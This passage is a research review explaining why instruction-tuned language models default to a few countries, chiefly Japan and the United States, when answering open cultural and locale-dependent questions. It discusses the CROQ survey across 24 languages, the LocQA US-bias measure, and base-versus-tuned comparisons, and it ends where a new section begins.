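# Cultural homogenisation in instruction-tuned language models: why answers to open questions concentrate on a few countries

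## What happens when a cultural question names no country

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about food, festivals or family life without saying which country they have in mind. One such question is "What traditional dances exist?" Flamenco is a good answer for Spain, kathak for India and tango for Argentina, so a model has to settle on a place before it can give a specific answer. Across many such questions, models settle on only a few places, which is one form of what researchers call cultural homogenisation.

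The dance question is one of 1,320 that Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, put to eight chatbots in 24 languages. Others ask which legends explain the land, what role neighbours play and which film industries exist. All are open cultural questions, meaning that they concern customs, arts, food or institutions, name no place, and have good answers that differ from place to place. The researchers added an instruction to every question to be brief and to choose the place. A chatbot could otherwise list dances from a dozen countries or ask the user which one was meant. With the instruction, nearly every reply settles on one place, and a second model can identify the country. The method therefore measures which country a chatbot defaults to when it has to choose, which is narrower than the range of answers a user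 might see in an ordinary chat.

Plain factual questions can have the same gap. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "What is the emergency phone number?", which has no answer without a locale, meaning a country or region with its own laws, measures and customs. The language of the question narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, since French, for example, is an official language of 29 countries. Different countries can also share an answer. The legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that answers "21" to a question in Indonesian could be drawing on either country. Cultural questions are convenient for this kind of research because a dance or a festival can usually be traced to a particular place.

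The country a model picks depends on probabilities. A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the words "I'll choose" the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.3 and "Ghana" a probability of 0.001. Then about 300 replies in a thousand will be about Japan and one will be about Ghana. Each of the 300 users gets a good answer about Japan, so the pattern is visible only to someone who counts the countries across many replies.

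### How training sets the probabilities

Training sets these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model receives text from a very large corpus and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments bring the model's probabilities closer to the patterns in the corpus, including which countries its writers mention when the subject is dance.

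Few developers publish what goes into each stage, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for the institute's models of the same name. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the dance question, it may well produce four more questions, as if continuing a school worksheet. To get answers from a base model, researchers usually have to show it a few questions with their answers first.

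Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model that only continues text to reply, by training it on example instructions paired with good answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) describe the model as learning both to follow instructions and to structure its answers at this stage. SFT for the chat version of Olmo 3 used about 2.2 million examples, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. The sources of these examples include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Earlier chatbots therefore wrote some of the answers, and any habit they had of naming the same countries could pass to the new model.

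The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one rated higher by people or by another model. Training raises the probability of the higher-rated answer relative to the other. Olmo 3's chat version used about 260,000 such pairs. Because each comparison involves only two answers, nothing in the procedure rewards a good spread of places across answers. If a well-written reply about Kyoto is rated above a clumsy one about Lagos, training favours the Kyoto reply, however many other replies are already about Kyoto. Olmo 3 then has a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a checker can confirm, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. A model that has been through SFT and any later stages is called instruction-tuned, and "instruction tuning" and "post-training" both refer to all of these stages together.

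These stages do reduce variety in general. Karouzos and colleagues compared the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, none of them about countries. In the chat version of the smaller Olmo 3 model, SFT removed 38% of the base model's variety and preference training removed another 23%. In the version that reasons at length before answering, SFT removed 62% and preference training only 4%.

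The distinction between a model before and after tuning is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so the Olmo 3 base model was already trained on some questions with answers. Much of the research on this subject compares a base model with its tuned version, which means it compares a model trained on less instruction data with one trained on more.

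### Regional concentration, and three things it is not

Regional concentration is the degree to which a model's answers to open cultural questions, taken together, refer to a few countries. A common measure is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of references that goes to each country. If a model refers to Japan in 60 answers out of 100, to the United States in 20, and to India and France in 10 each, its entropy is about 1.09. Raising *e* to that power gives an effective number of countries of about 3.0, which means the entropy is about the same as if the model referred to three countries equally often. Dividing the entropy by its maximum for four countries, ln 4, gives a normalised entropy of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Normalised entropy can mislead because it is calculated only over the countries the model names. A model that referred only to Japan and the United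 States, equally often, would score 1.

Whether a reference is foreign also depends on the language of the question. When the question is in Japanese, Japan is an own-country reference, and an expected one, because Japanese is an official language there. It would be a foreign reference if the question were in Swahili. Country is only a proxy for culture, so a Basque sword dance and flamenco both count as Spain. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that language researchers rarely define culture and instead work with proxies such as region and language.

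Regional concentration is different from lacking knowledge of other countries, expressing one country's values, or repeating the same answer, though people easily confuse them. For example, a model asked a hundred times for a wedding custom might describe Japanese customs in eighty of its replies, with different customs and wording each time. The same model might describe Ghanaian weddings accurately when asked about them, and its answers to a survey on family and authority might be close to the American average rather than the Japanese one.

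Real models show a similar gap between what they know and what they assume. Mor-Lan and colleagues separate a model's capabilities (can it give the right answer for Indonesia?) from its propensities (which country does it assume when nobody names one?). Most cultural tests name the country in the question, so they test capability, and a model could pass all of them and still assume one of very few countries when the question names none.

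Researchers usually measure a model's values with a questionnaire written for people. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave five openly downloadable models ten questions from international values surveys, about topics such as happiness, trust and national pride. When the prompt named no country, the answers fell in a narrow, Western-leaning part of the map that social scientists use to compare countries. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used another questionnaire, which scores a population on six dimensions such as its attitude to hierarchy. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored closest to the United States, less than 9 points away per dimension on average, and far from Japan. But when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 their open questions, it named Japan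 about twice as often as the United States among foreign countries. The comparison is loose because these are two versions of the model, but it suggests that a model can give survey answers close to those of the United States and still mention Japan more often as an example.

Models can also give similar answers that don't involve any country. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

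### The Thanksgiving study of 2023

Wang, Jiao and colleagues made an early attempt to measure cultural defaults in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023). They tested three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the request "Please list 10 … for me", filling the gap with public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history or mountains. They translated the request into ten other languages and, for ChatGPT and GPT-4, entered it on the public websites.

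The researchers used Wikipedia to find the origin of each item the model listed, and gave a point if the item belonged to the culture of the question's language. The total, out of 10, is the In-Culture Score. For example, Thanksgiving earns a point in English but not in Chinese, while New Year's Day earns a point in every language.

ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 across nine other languages, while GPT-4 averaged 7.5 and 1.2 (the published scores leave out Hindi). The older text-davinci-003 scored somewhat higher, at 8.8 in English and 3.1 in the other languages. When asked in Chinese for ten public holidays, ChatGPT included Thanksgiving, Halloween, St Patrick's Day and Independence Day on 4 July, and the only traditional Chinese festival it listed was the Lunar New Year. The gap was widest for songs, where both ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored 10 in English and 0 in all nine other languages.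 The pattern held in three further rounds with later versions of the two models, in which no language other than English averaged above 1.8.

ChatGPT's average outside English rose from 1.4 to 9.9 when the request began with "In the culture of" and the name of the language, so the earlier low average was not due to a lack of knowledge. The Chinese list now included the Lantern Festival, Tomb Sweeping Day and the Dragon Boat Festival. A vaguer instruction, to consider the culture associated with the language of the query, did not raise the average (1.1), and ChatGPT replied that it had no specific culture.

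It is debatable how bad the low scores are. Someone who asks in Korean for ten songs has not asked for Korean songs, so a list of world-famous ones is a defensible reply. The asymmetry is harder to defend, since the same request in English returned almost only English-language songs. The score also groups answers by language rather than by country. Thanksgiving counts as "English culture" because the United States, Canada, Grenada, Saint Lucia and Liberia celebrate it, so the study cannot distinguish concentration on the United States from a spread across the English-speaking world. Later researchers counted countries instead. In the 2026 survey, the newer models mostly answered with a country where the question's language is official, and when they named another country, it was most often Japan or the United States.

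Wang and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to the dominance of English in the training data. As evidence, they tested Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which was trained on comparable amounts of Chinese and English text, and it scored 7.6 in Chinese. But they also noticed that OpenAI's models had become more English-centred with each release, and suggested that safety training, most of it in English, might be responsible. The 2023 paper therefore offered both pretraining and later training as explanations. Researchers have since argued largely about which is right, and more recently about how large the problem is.

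Fernandez de Landa and colleagues argue that instruction tuning causes the concentration, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the base models they tested spread their references more evenly than the tuned versions did. Fortier and colleagues, who studied metaphors rather than countries, argue that models already converge on the same few ideas after pretraining, and that tuning reveals or amplifies this. Schaeffer and colleagues, who studied answers in general, argue that much of the reported sameness comes from how researchers measure it, since any two answers to the same prompt will look alike to some degree.

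## Which countries chatbots name in 24 languages

The broadest evidence on the size of the problem comes from a survey by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, which used 1,320 Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ). Each of the eight models answered every question once in each of the 24 languages, giving 10,560 answers per language and about 253,000 in total. The counts confirm the preference for Japan and the United States, but Japan's lead depends heavily on the language and subject of the question.

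### How the survey worked

The researchers first merged the topics of earlier cultural tests into a list of 66 subtopics in 11 domains. The list includes obvious choices, such as dance, cuisine and festivals, and broader ones, such as land use, borders, public health and key industries. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, drafted questions for the list, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental mentions of places by hand. This left an average of 20 questions per subtopic, which they translated into languages as different in size as English, with about 1.5 billion speakers, and Basque, with about 800,000.

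The eight models came from eight developers: GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), Command R (Cohere), Magistral Small (Mistral), Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek). Newer models have superseded all of them. Several were also their developers' smaller, cheaper models at release, so the results may not apply even to the largest models of the same period.

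GPT-4o mini also served as the judge, listing up to five countries or regions that each answer referred to. The researchers tried three sets of instructions for it. One allowed only places named outright, another allowed any reasonable inference, and the third, which they adopted, prioritised explicit mentions but permitted a little inference where necessary. They then read 264 answers themselves, one per subtopic in each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found that the judge had identified the right country in 98% of them. Nobody checked its lists in the other 20 languages, which hardly matters for German but does for languages with very little text online, such as Hausa and Amharic.

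### The home country, then Japan and the United States

The language of the question has the largest effect on which country a chatbot names. Averaged over the 24 languages, 66% of answers referred to a country associated with the question's language. This share ranged from 43% to 78% across models. In another 6% of answers, the judge found no country.

An own-country reference may be to a country other than the user's. In French, 78% of the own-country references were to France, and in Portuguese 80% were to Brazil. In English, the United States took 63%, India 22% and the United Kingdom 10%, leaving about 180 references for Nigeria, Kenya, Australia, Ireland and all the other countries where English is official. Arabic answers were spread more widely, with Egypt at only 22%. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar tendency with factual questions, and on leisure and culture their models strongly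 favoured the most populous of the countries that share a language. Someone in Dakar who asks in French about wedding customs will therefore probably read about France, and the answer will still count as own-country.

Japan received the most foreign references from five of the eight models and the United States from two, and the two countries tied for the remaining model. The paper's text puts Japan first for six models, which doesn't match its table. On average, Japan received 577 foreign references per language and the United States 414. India, China and France followed with 150 to 200 each.

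These averages make Japan's lead look larger than it is. Japan's figure includes English, the language in which models named it most often, while the American figure leaves English out because the United States is not foreign there. In the 22 languages in which both countries are foreign, the published counts add up to 10,368 references to Japan and 8,782 to the United States, a lead of 18%. Japan leads in 11 of these languages, including Chinese, Russian, French, German and Spanish, which all have a lot of text online. The United States leads in the other 11, including Korean, Persian, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili, Amharic and Hausa.

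English and Chinese alone account for 37% of foreign references to Japan, so the "obsession" in the paper's title appears mostly in a few large languages. It is strongest in English, the only language in which the researchers compared base models with tuned ones.

### The English answers in detail

Of the 10,560 answers in English, 2,893 named Japan (27%) and 2,028 named the United States (19%). India came third with 695 (7%). China, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Mexico had about 3% each, and Russia had 57 (0.5%).

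Japan has about 1.5% of the world's population, and its share of the models' answers was roughly 18 times that. The United States has about 4% of the population, and its share of the answers was between four and five times as large. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, but India's share of the answers was a bit more than a third of its share of the population, and China's was about a fifth.

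Population is only a rough basis for comparison, because a custom from Tonga is as good an answer as one from China. If every country had an equal chance, each would get about 0.5% of the answers, and Japan gets more than fifty times that share. The models also named Japan nine times as often as Britain, although a chatbot that picked examples its readers would recognise should name Britain at least as often as Japan.

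The rest of the answers were spread thinly over many places. In English, each model named 157 different countries or regions on average, and the normalised entropy was 0.69. Raising 157 to the power of 0.69 gives an effective number of countries of around 30, though this is a rough conversion because both published figures are averages over the eight models. A user who asks a single question in English has almost an even chance of getting Japan or the United States. Most of the world's countries come up across all 1,320 questions, but usually only once or twice each.

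### How the subject changes the country

Japan ranks first overall, but the United States leads in geography and the economy, and Japan falls to third in politics and fourth in history. Japan's overall lead must therefore come from the other domains, which include food, the arts, beliefs and daily life.

The headline result therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. The arts have nine subtopics, more than any other domain, and health has only four. Geography, politics, history and the economy together have 26 of the 66. A list with more subtopics on government and business would have produced more references to the United States and fewer to Japan from the same models.

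Mor-Lan and colleagues' results on factual questions show the same division. Their score for how strongly models default to the American answer was between 0.23 and 0.30 for questions about language and about the state and its infrastructure, but 0.07 for questions about leisure and culture.

The American default is even stronger on questions of law and public services. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", that named no country. An annotator fluent in both languages read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model produced each, and recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. When the models were told to give only one answer, 74.5% of the English answers assumed American rules and 53.3% of the Mandarin answers assumed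 Chinese rules. Without that instruction, the English answers were often general or comparative. All seven models showed the same pattern, including the three from Chinese developers.

Accountants and employment advisers have already seen the consequences. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to their clients. American tax rules are wrong for a Canadian, whereas a Japanese tea ceremony is at least a true answer to an open question about customs. However, the tested prompts were bare noun phrases, and a real user would often mention something that indicates the country.

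The results also depend on the method of measurement. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemma-2-9B with prompts that named no culture, in which 33.1% of the answers were closest to the culture of the United States and 26.9% to that of the United Kingdom. But when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put their English questions to the tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, it named Japan in 269 of 1,320 answers, the United States in 217 and the United Kingdom in 69.

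The two results can both be right. An answer that names no country can still resemble one culture more than another, and a paragraph in English about family meals or office manners may well reflect American or British customs by default. When the same model has to pick a country to write about, it often picks Japan. A count of named countries misses the cultural assumptions in the writing, so it probably understates the Anglo-American influence on the answers.

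### Why answers in some languages stay at home

The answers vary more by language than by subject. The table covers 11 of the 24 languages. The percentages are shares of the 10,560 answers in each language, and the last column is the average number of different countries or regions that a model named. In the English row, the own-country share includes the United States.

| Language | Share of web text | Own country | Japan | United States | No country found | Places named |
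|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31% | 27% | 19% | 2% | 157 |
| Russian | 6.1% | 36% | 13% | 6% | 2% | 146 |
| Chinese | 5.2% | 48% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 142 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 66% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 136 |
| Korean | 0.78% | 59% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 112 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 16% | 56 |
| Catalan | 0.17% | 72% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 121 |
| Swahili | 0.010% | 78% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 89 |
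| Amharic | 0.0033% | 77% | 0.4% | 1% | 11% | 38 |
| Hausa | 0.0027% | 51% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 31% | 49 |
| Assamese | 0.0025% | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% | 41 |

The researchers used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in for its amount of pretraining text. They ranked the 24 languages by web share and by the number of places named. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.843, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relation. For individual models it ranged from 0.63 (Command R) to 0.81 (Qwen3-Next). The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the raw numbers fit a straight line, was weaker at 0.50. This is expected because English has 45% of the text and no other language has much more than 6%.

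Fernandez de Landa and colleagues propose that models trained on little text in a language fall back on their strongest association with it, the country where people speak it. This is plausible. People in Nigeria and Niger write most of the Hausa on the web, presumably mainly about life there. English text covers the dances and festivals of nearly every country, so a model asked in English can draw its answer from almost any country. To describe a Peruvian festival in Hausa, a model would have to use what it learned almost entirely from text in other languages. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and the correlation on its own can't confirm it.

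The correlation is partly arithmetic. When more answers name the language's own country, fewer can name others, so a low number of places partly reflects a high own-country share. Web share also leaves much unexplained. Hindi and Catalan have nearly the same amount of text in Common Crawl, though Hindi has about 609 million speakers and Catalan 9 million. Yet models named 56 places in Hindi and 121 in Catalan.

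Models also differ widely within a language. Claude 3.5 Haiku named 18 places in Hindi, and DeepSeek-V3.2 named 107. In Hausa, the count ranged from 11 for Magistral Small to 86 for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. Something in how developers build their models must matter too, because if scarce text were the only cause, we would expect all the models to do about equally badly in Hausa. The survey does not show what that something is.

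The answers with no country are harder to interpret. They make up 31% of answers in Hausa, 16% in Hindi, 15% in Korean, 11% in Amharic and 1% in Assamese. A lack of training text does not explain these differences well, because Assamese has slightly less text than Hausa, while Hindi and Korean have far more. Some of these answers may be garbled or too general to belong to any country. In others, the translated instruction to choose a place may not have worked, or GPT-4o mini may have failed to recognise a country's name. Checking a few hundred answers in Hausa, Hindi and Korean by hand would probably identify the causes.

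Naming a country where the user's language is spoken may not be a fault. A person who asks in Amharic about wedding customs very likely lives in Ethiopia or has family there, so an Ethiopian answer is a sensible guess. The survey counts both the low number of places in Amharic and the dominance of Japan in English as low diversity, but the Amharic pattern may be what most users want. It would be more worrying if models could not give a foreign example in Amharic even on request, but the survey didn't include such requests.

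### What newer models do

No one appears to have rerun CROQ on the models of late 2026. Wang and Suresh's study of legal prompts comes closest. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all newer than the models from the same developers in CROQ. It found that newer models still assume a country when the prompt doesn't name one, but it labelled answers only as the United States, China or "other", so it doesn't show how often they assume Japan.

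*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tests a much larger set of models with prompts such as "Name a tree", each with an instruction to reply in one word. The first version, from July 2026, put 31 prompts to 44 models. The current version, from October, puts each of 96 prompts to 105 models eight times, and includes newer releases from all eight developers in CROQ. The scoring needs no judge because a program can count identical words. Agreement between models is often very high. In the July version, 94% of the answers to the tree prompt were "oak".

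In several of the census prompts, models have to name something that reveals a place, such as a country, city, language, landmark, river or currency. In the October version, the most common answer to the country prompt made up 31% of the total, and the United States appeared twice in 820 answers. In the July version, Canada came first with 56 of 174 answers, Japan and France had 41 each, and the United States had one.

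This is almost the reverse of the result on legal questions, and it also differs from CROQ. Parikh suggests that models choose the blandest unambiguous member of a category and avoid any answer with "an edge", such as a political connotation, which would explain Canada's popularity. Another possible reason is that the prompt asks for one word and "United States" is two. "USA" would have qualified, but the limit may still have made models less likely to name the country. Dropping the limit barely changed the most common answer for trees and flowers, but their names don't have this problem.

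People answer the country question differently. In a study of American undergraduates from around 2004, which Parikh uses for comparison, 66% named the United States first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the study shares with the census, but country was one of the two exceptions. Unlike the students, a chatbot has no obvious home country to name, at least when the question is in English.

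The census also gives evidence that models don't simply repeat whatever is most common in their training text. In the July version, the favourite answer was the most frequent word in general English text in only 6 of 31 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", for example, but 158 of 176 answers to the vegetable prompt were "carrot" and one was "potato". On average, the favourite took 61% of answers, compared with about 20% if models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency. The pattern may not hold for countries, but it makes it unsafe to assume that Japan comes first because the web mentions it most.

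The census can show whether newer models are more varied, because it scores each model by how common its answers are among all the other models. An answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit, one that a quarter give scores 2 bits, and so on. A model with a low average mostly gives the same answers as the rest. Four of the CROQ models, or very close relatives of them, are in the October version of the census, and in each case a later model from the same developer scores lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 1.63 bits and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.20. Llama 4 Maverick averages 2.05, and Muse Spark 1.3, one of Meta's newer models, averages 1.14. DeepSeek V3.2 averages 3.23 and V4 Pro 1.81. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini averages 1.92 and GPT-6 Luna 1.60, but their margins of error overlap.

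The trend has exceptions. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 1.19 and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scores 1.98. Recent models make up much of the panel, which alone could make their answers look typical. Parikh checked for this in the July version by scoring every model against samples with equal numbers from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed.

Most of the 96 prompts aren't about countries, so these scores are only indirect evidence about cultural questions. They do make it unlikely that regional concentration has faded just because the models are newer. It is harder to guess whether Japan still comes first. The prompt that simply asked for a country produced Canada more often than Japan, and legal questions in English produced the United States. Japan's lead may therefore be specific to questions about culture, and perhaps to the models that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested.

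## The view that instruction tuning creates the concentration

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues attribute the preference for Japan and the United States to instruction tuning, particularly the data used in supervised fine-tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues similarly conclude that models favour American answers to factual questions more after instruction tuning, an effect they call a "Cultural Alignment Tax". Both groups compared models before and after tuning. This is possible only when a developer releases both versions, so the comparisons don't cover the base models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

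### Eight models before and after tuning

The CROQ comparison used eight open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The base and instruction-tuned versions of each model answered the 1,320 questions in English. For the base versions, the researchers put four worked examples before each question. Two were factual (who wrote *1984*, and the chemical symbol for water), and two were cultural questions with answers that began "I'll choose" and named a country. If the model simply repeated one of the example countries, the researchers counted the reply as a non-answer. The tuned versions received the questions in the usual chat format.

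The table shows how many of the 1,320 answers referred to each country before and after tuning, along with the normalised entropy.

| Model | Japan | United States | India | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 200 → 121 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 199 → 125 | 0.79 → 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 169 → 104 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
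| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 128 → 58 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 93 → 86 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 98 → 74 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 131 → 58 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 150 → 106 | 0.66 → 0.60 |
| Average | 148 → 341 | 299 → 343 | 146 → 92 | 0.73 → 0.65 |

References to Japan rose and references to India fell in all eight models. Before tuning, the models named the two countries equally often on average. Afterwards, they named Japan almost four times as often as India. References to several other countries also fell. The average for France dropped from 53 to 23 and the average for Russia from 26 to 3, while the United Kingdom stayed at about 40.

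The United States fits the account less well. The paper describes a sharp rise in American references across all the model families, but its figures show a rise in four models and a fall in the other four. Mistral 7B accounts for the entire average increase. The comparison therefore supports a strong effect of tuning on references to Japan and an effect on references to the United States that varies by model.

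Tuning also raised the average number of countries or regions in a model's answers from 116 to 149, but the top two made up a larger share of the answers than before. Normalised entropy fell in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

Base models failed to give a usable place in 243 answers on average, and tuned models in only 13, so the tuned models had more usable answers to count towards each country. This explains some of Japan's increase, but its share of the usable answers still nearly doubled. The prompts also differed. To test whether this mattered, the researchers gave three tuned models from the Allen Institute for AI the same worked examples as the base models. The answers shifted somewhat, more so in the two smaller models, but Japan and the United States remained prominent.

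### Where in training the change appears

The Allen Institute also releases each model as it was after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and before the later stages, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues could follow four models through training. Each cell gives the results for the base model, the model after SFT and the final model, in that order.

| Model | Japan | United States | Normalised entropy |
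|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, chat version | 35, 395, 478 | 186, 212, 171 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 35, 453, 386 | 186, 213, 289 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64, 130, 163 | 97, 520, 566 | 0.84, 0.63, 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61, 361, 221 | 216, 390, 368 | 0.77, 0.65, 0.71 |

In all four models, the largest rise in references to Japan and the largest fall in entropy came at the SFT stage. Preference training and reinforcement learning then raised Japan's count in two models and lowered it in the other two. This pattern is the main reason the researchers blame SFT. Olmo 3's base model is a weak baseline, since it gave no usable place in 608 of its 1,320 answers. But Japan made up only 5% of the answers that did name a place, compared with 32% after SFT.

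The training sequence for the chat version of Olmo 3 is more complicated than the table suggests. Ettinger and colleagues began its SFT from the reasoning version, which had already been through SFT, because this improved the chat model's performance. References to Japan rose from 35 in the base model to 453 after the first round of SFT, then fell to 395 after a second round on different data. The second round also raised references to France from 18 to 109 and to Italy from 32 to 64. If SFT always pushed models towards Japan, the second round should have raised the count for Japan further, so the fall suggests that the choice of data matters.

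Research on variety in general gives the same impression. Karouzos and colleagues found that the second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, and they attribute the recovery to its wider range of sources. The Allen Institute also released versions of Olmo 3 that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or preference training. These versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but the CROQ comparison didn't include them. If they answered its questions reliably and still named Japan as rarely as the base model did, the case against SFT would be much stronger. At present that case has a gap, because SFT is also the stage at which a model learns to answer questions properly, and this could make visible a preference that the base model already had.

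### American answers to factual questions

The other main evidence comes from LocQA, a set of 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the locale, such as the national currency, the shape of a stop sign, the retirement age and the name of the first minister of defence. Mor-Lan and colleagues had 16 bilingual annotators translate the questions into 12 languages and supply answers for 49 locales, 20 of them for Spanish. They then put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. Unlike in CROQ, the models received only the question, with no instruction to be brief or to choose a place.

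The main score measures how much more often a model gives the American answer than it would by coincidence:

US bias = observed rate − expected rate

The observed rate is the share of questions for which the reply includes the American answer. The expected rate is the share of correct local answers that happen to match the American one. Suppose the test had only four questions in Indonesian, about the drinking age, the currency, the dialling code and the emergency number, and Indonesia was the only locale. Only the drinking age (21) is the same in Indonesia and the United States, so the expected rate is 0.25. A model that gave only Indonesian answers would have an observed rate of 0.25 and a score of 0. If it also mentioned the American dialling code and gave 911 as the emergency number, its observed rate would be 0.75 and its score 0.5. The researchers calculated the score for each of the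 11 languages other than English and averaged the results.

Across the 32 models, the average US bias was 0.24. The American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the tested models, identified the answers in each reply. It agreed with human readers in 92% of 80 cases, and repeating the process with GPT-5-mini produced almost the same scores.

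In most of these replies, or 17.5% of all replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. For example, a model asked in Korean for "my" dialling code listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model preferred an American answer that is also correct in some places where people speak the language, such as 911 in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. The American answer completely replaced the local one in 6.5% of replies. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date for the US constitution.

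Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured bias between countries that share a language. For each country, they divided its share of the model's answers by its share of the correct answers in the dataset, so a score of 1 is neutral. Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States scored above 1 in Spanish, while Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua scored below 1. The score tended to rise with population, but a country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher. Population explained 41% of the variation in scores.

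The researchers compared base and tuned versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave both versions the same three examples, all with answers that are true everywhere, such as the largest ocean and the sum of 2 and 2. In every model family, the tuned versions had a higher US bias than the base versions. Larger models also had a higher US bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. Bias between countries that share a language usually fell instead.

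Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to longer answers. Asked in French for the national currency, a base model might just name the euro. A model tuned to be helpful might list the euro, the Swiss franc and the Canadian dollar, which makes France less dominant, and then add the US dollar. US bias rose most in the models whose lists grew most after tuning, with a correlation of 0.95. The link between longer lists and lower bias within a language was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

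If this explanation is right, LocQA and CROQ measured different effects of tuning. A reply with four answers has more chances to include an American one than a reply with a single answer. The count of answers also appears to include the American answer, which would make part of the 0.95 correlation automatic. CROQ's instruction to choose one place largely prevents such lists, and the American count on CROQ rose in only half the models. LocQA is good evidence that tuned models bring up the United States without being asked about it, but weaker evidence that they would choose it more often if they could give only one answer.

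The researchers then removed the ambiguity by naming the locale, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Models still made errors, and the American answer made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models. The correlation was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with more than 70% of answers correct. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the American default persists as models improve. But a larger share of errors can be a smaller number. If a model makes 100 errors and 20 are American, the share is 20%, while if a better model makes 20 errors and 8 are American, the share is 40%. The test also compared stronger models with weaker ones rather than tuned models with their base versions, so it doesn't show that tuning is responsible.

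Earlier research had found a similar shift in opinions. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered to compare models at successive stages of training. The Llama 2 base model's answers agreed with Nigerians' slightly more than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. The chat version's answers agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points, and every other model in the study made the same switch. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia. These shifts are in values rather than default countries, but they are further evidence that tuning can change a model's geographical leanings.

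### What in the tuning could cause it

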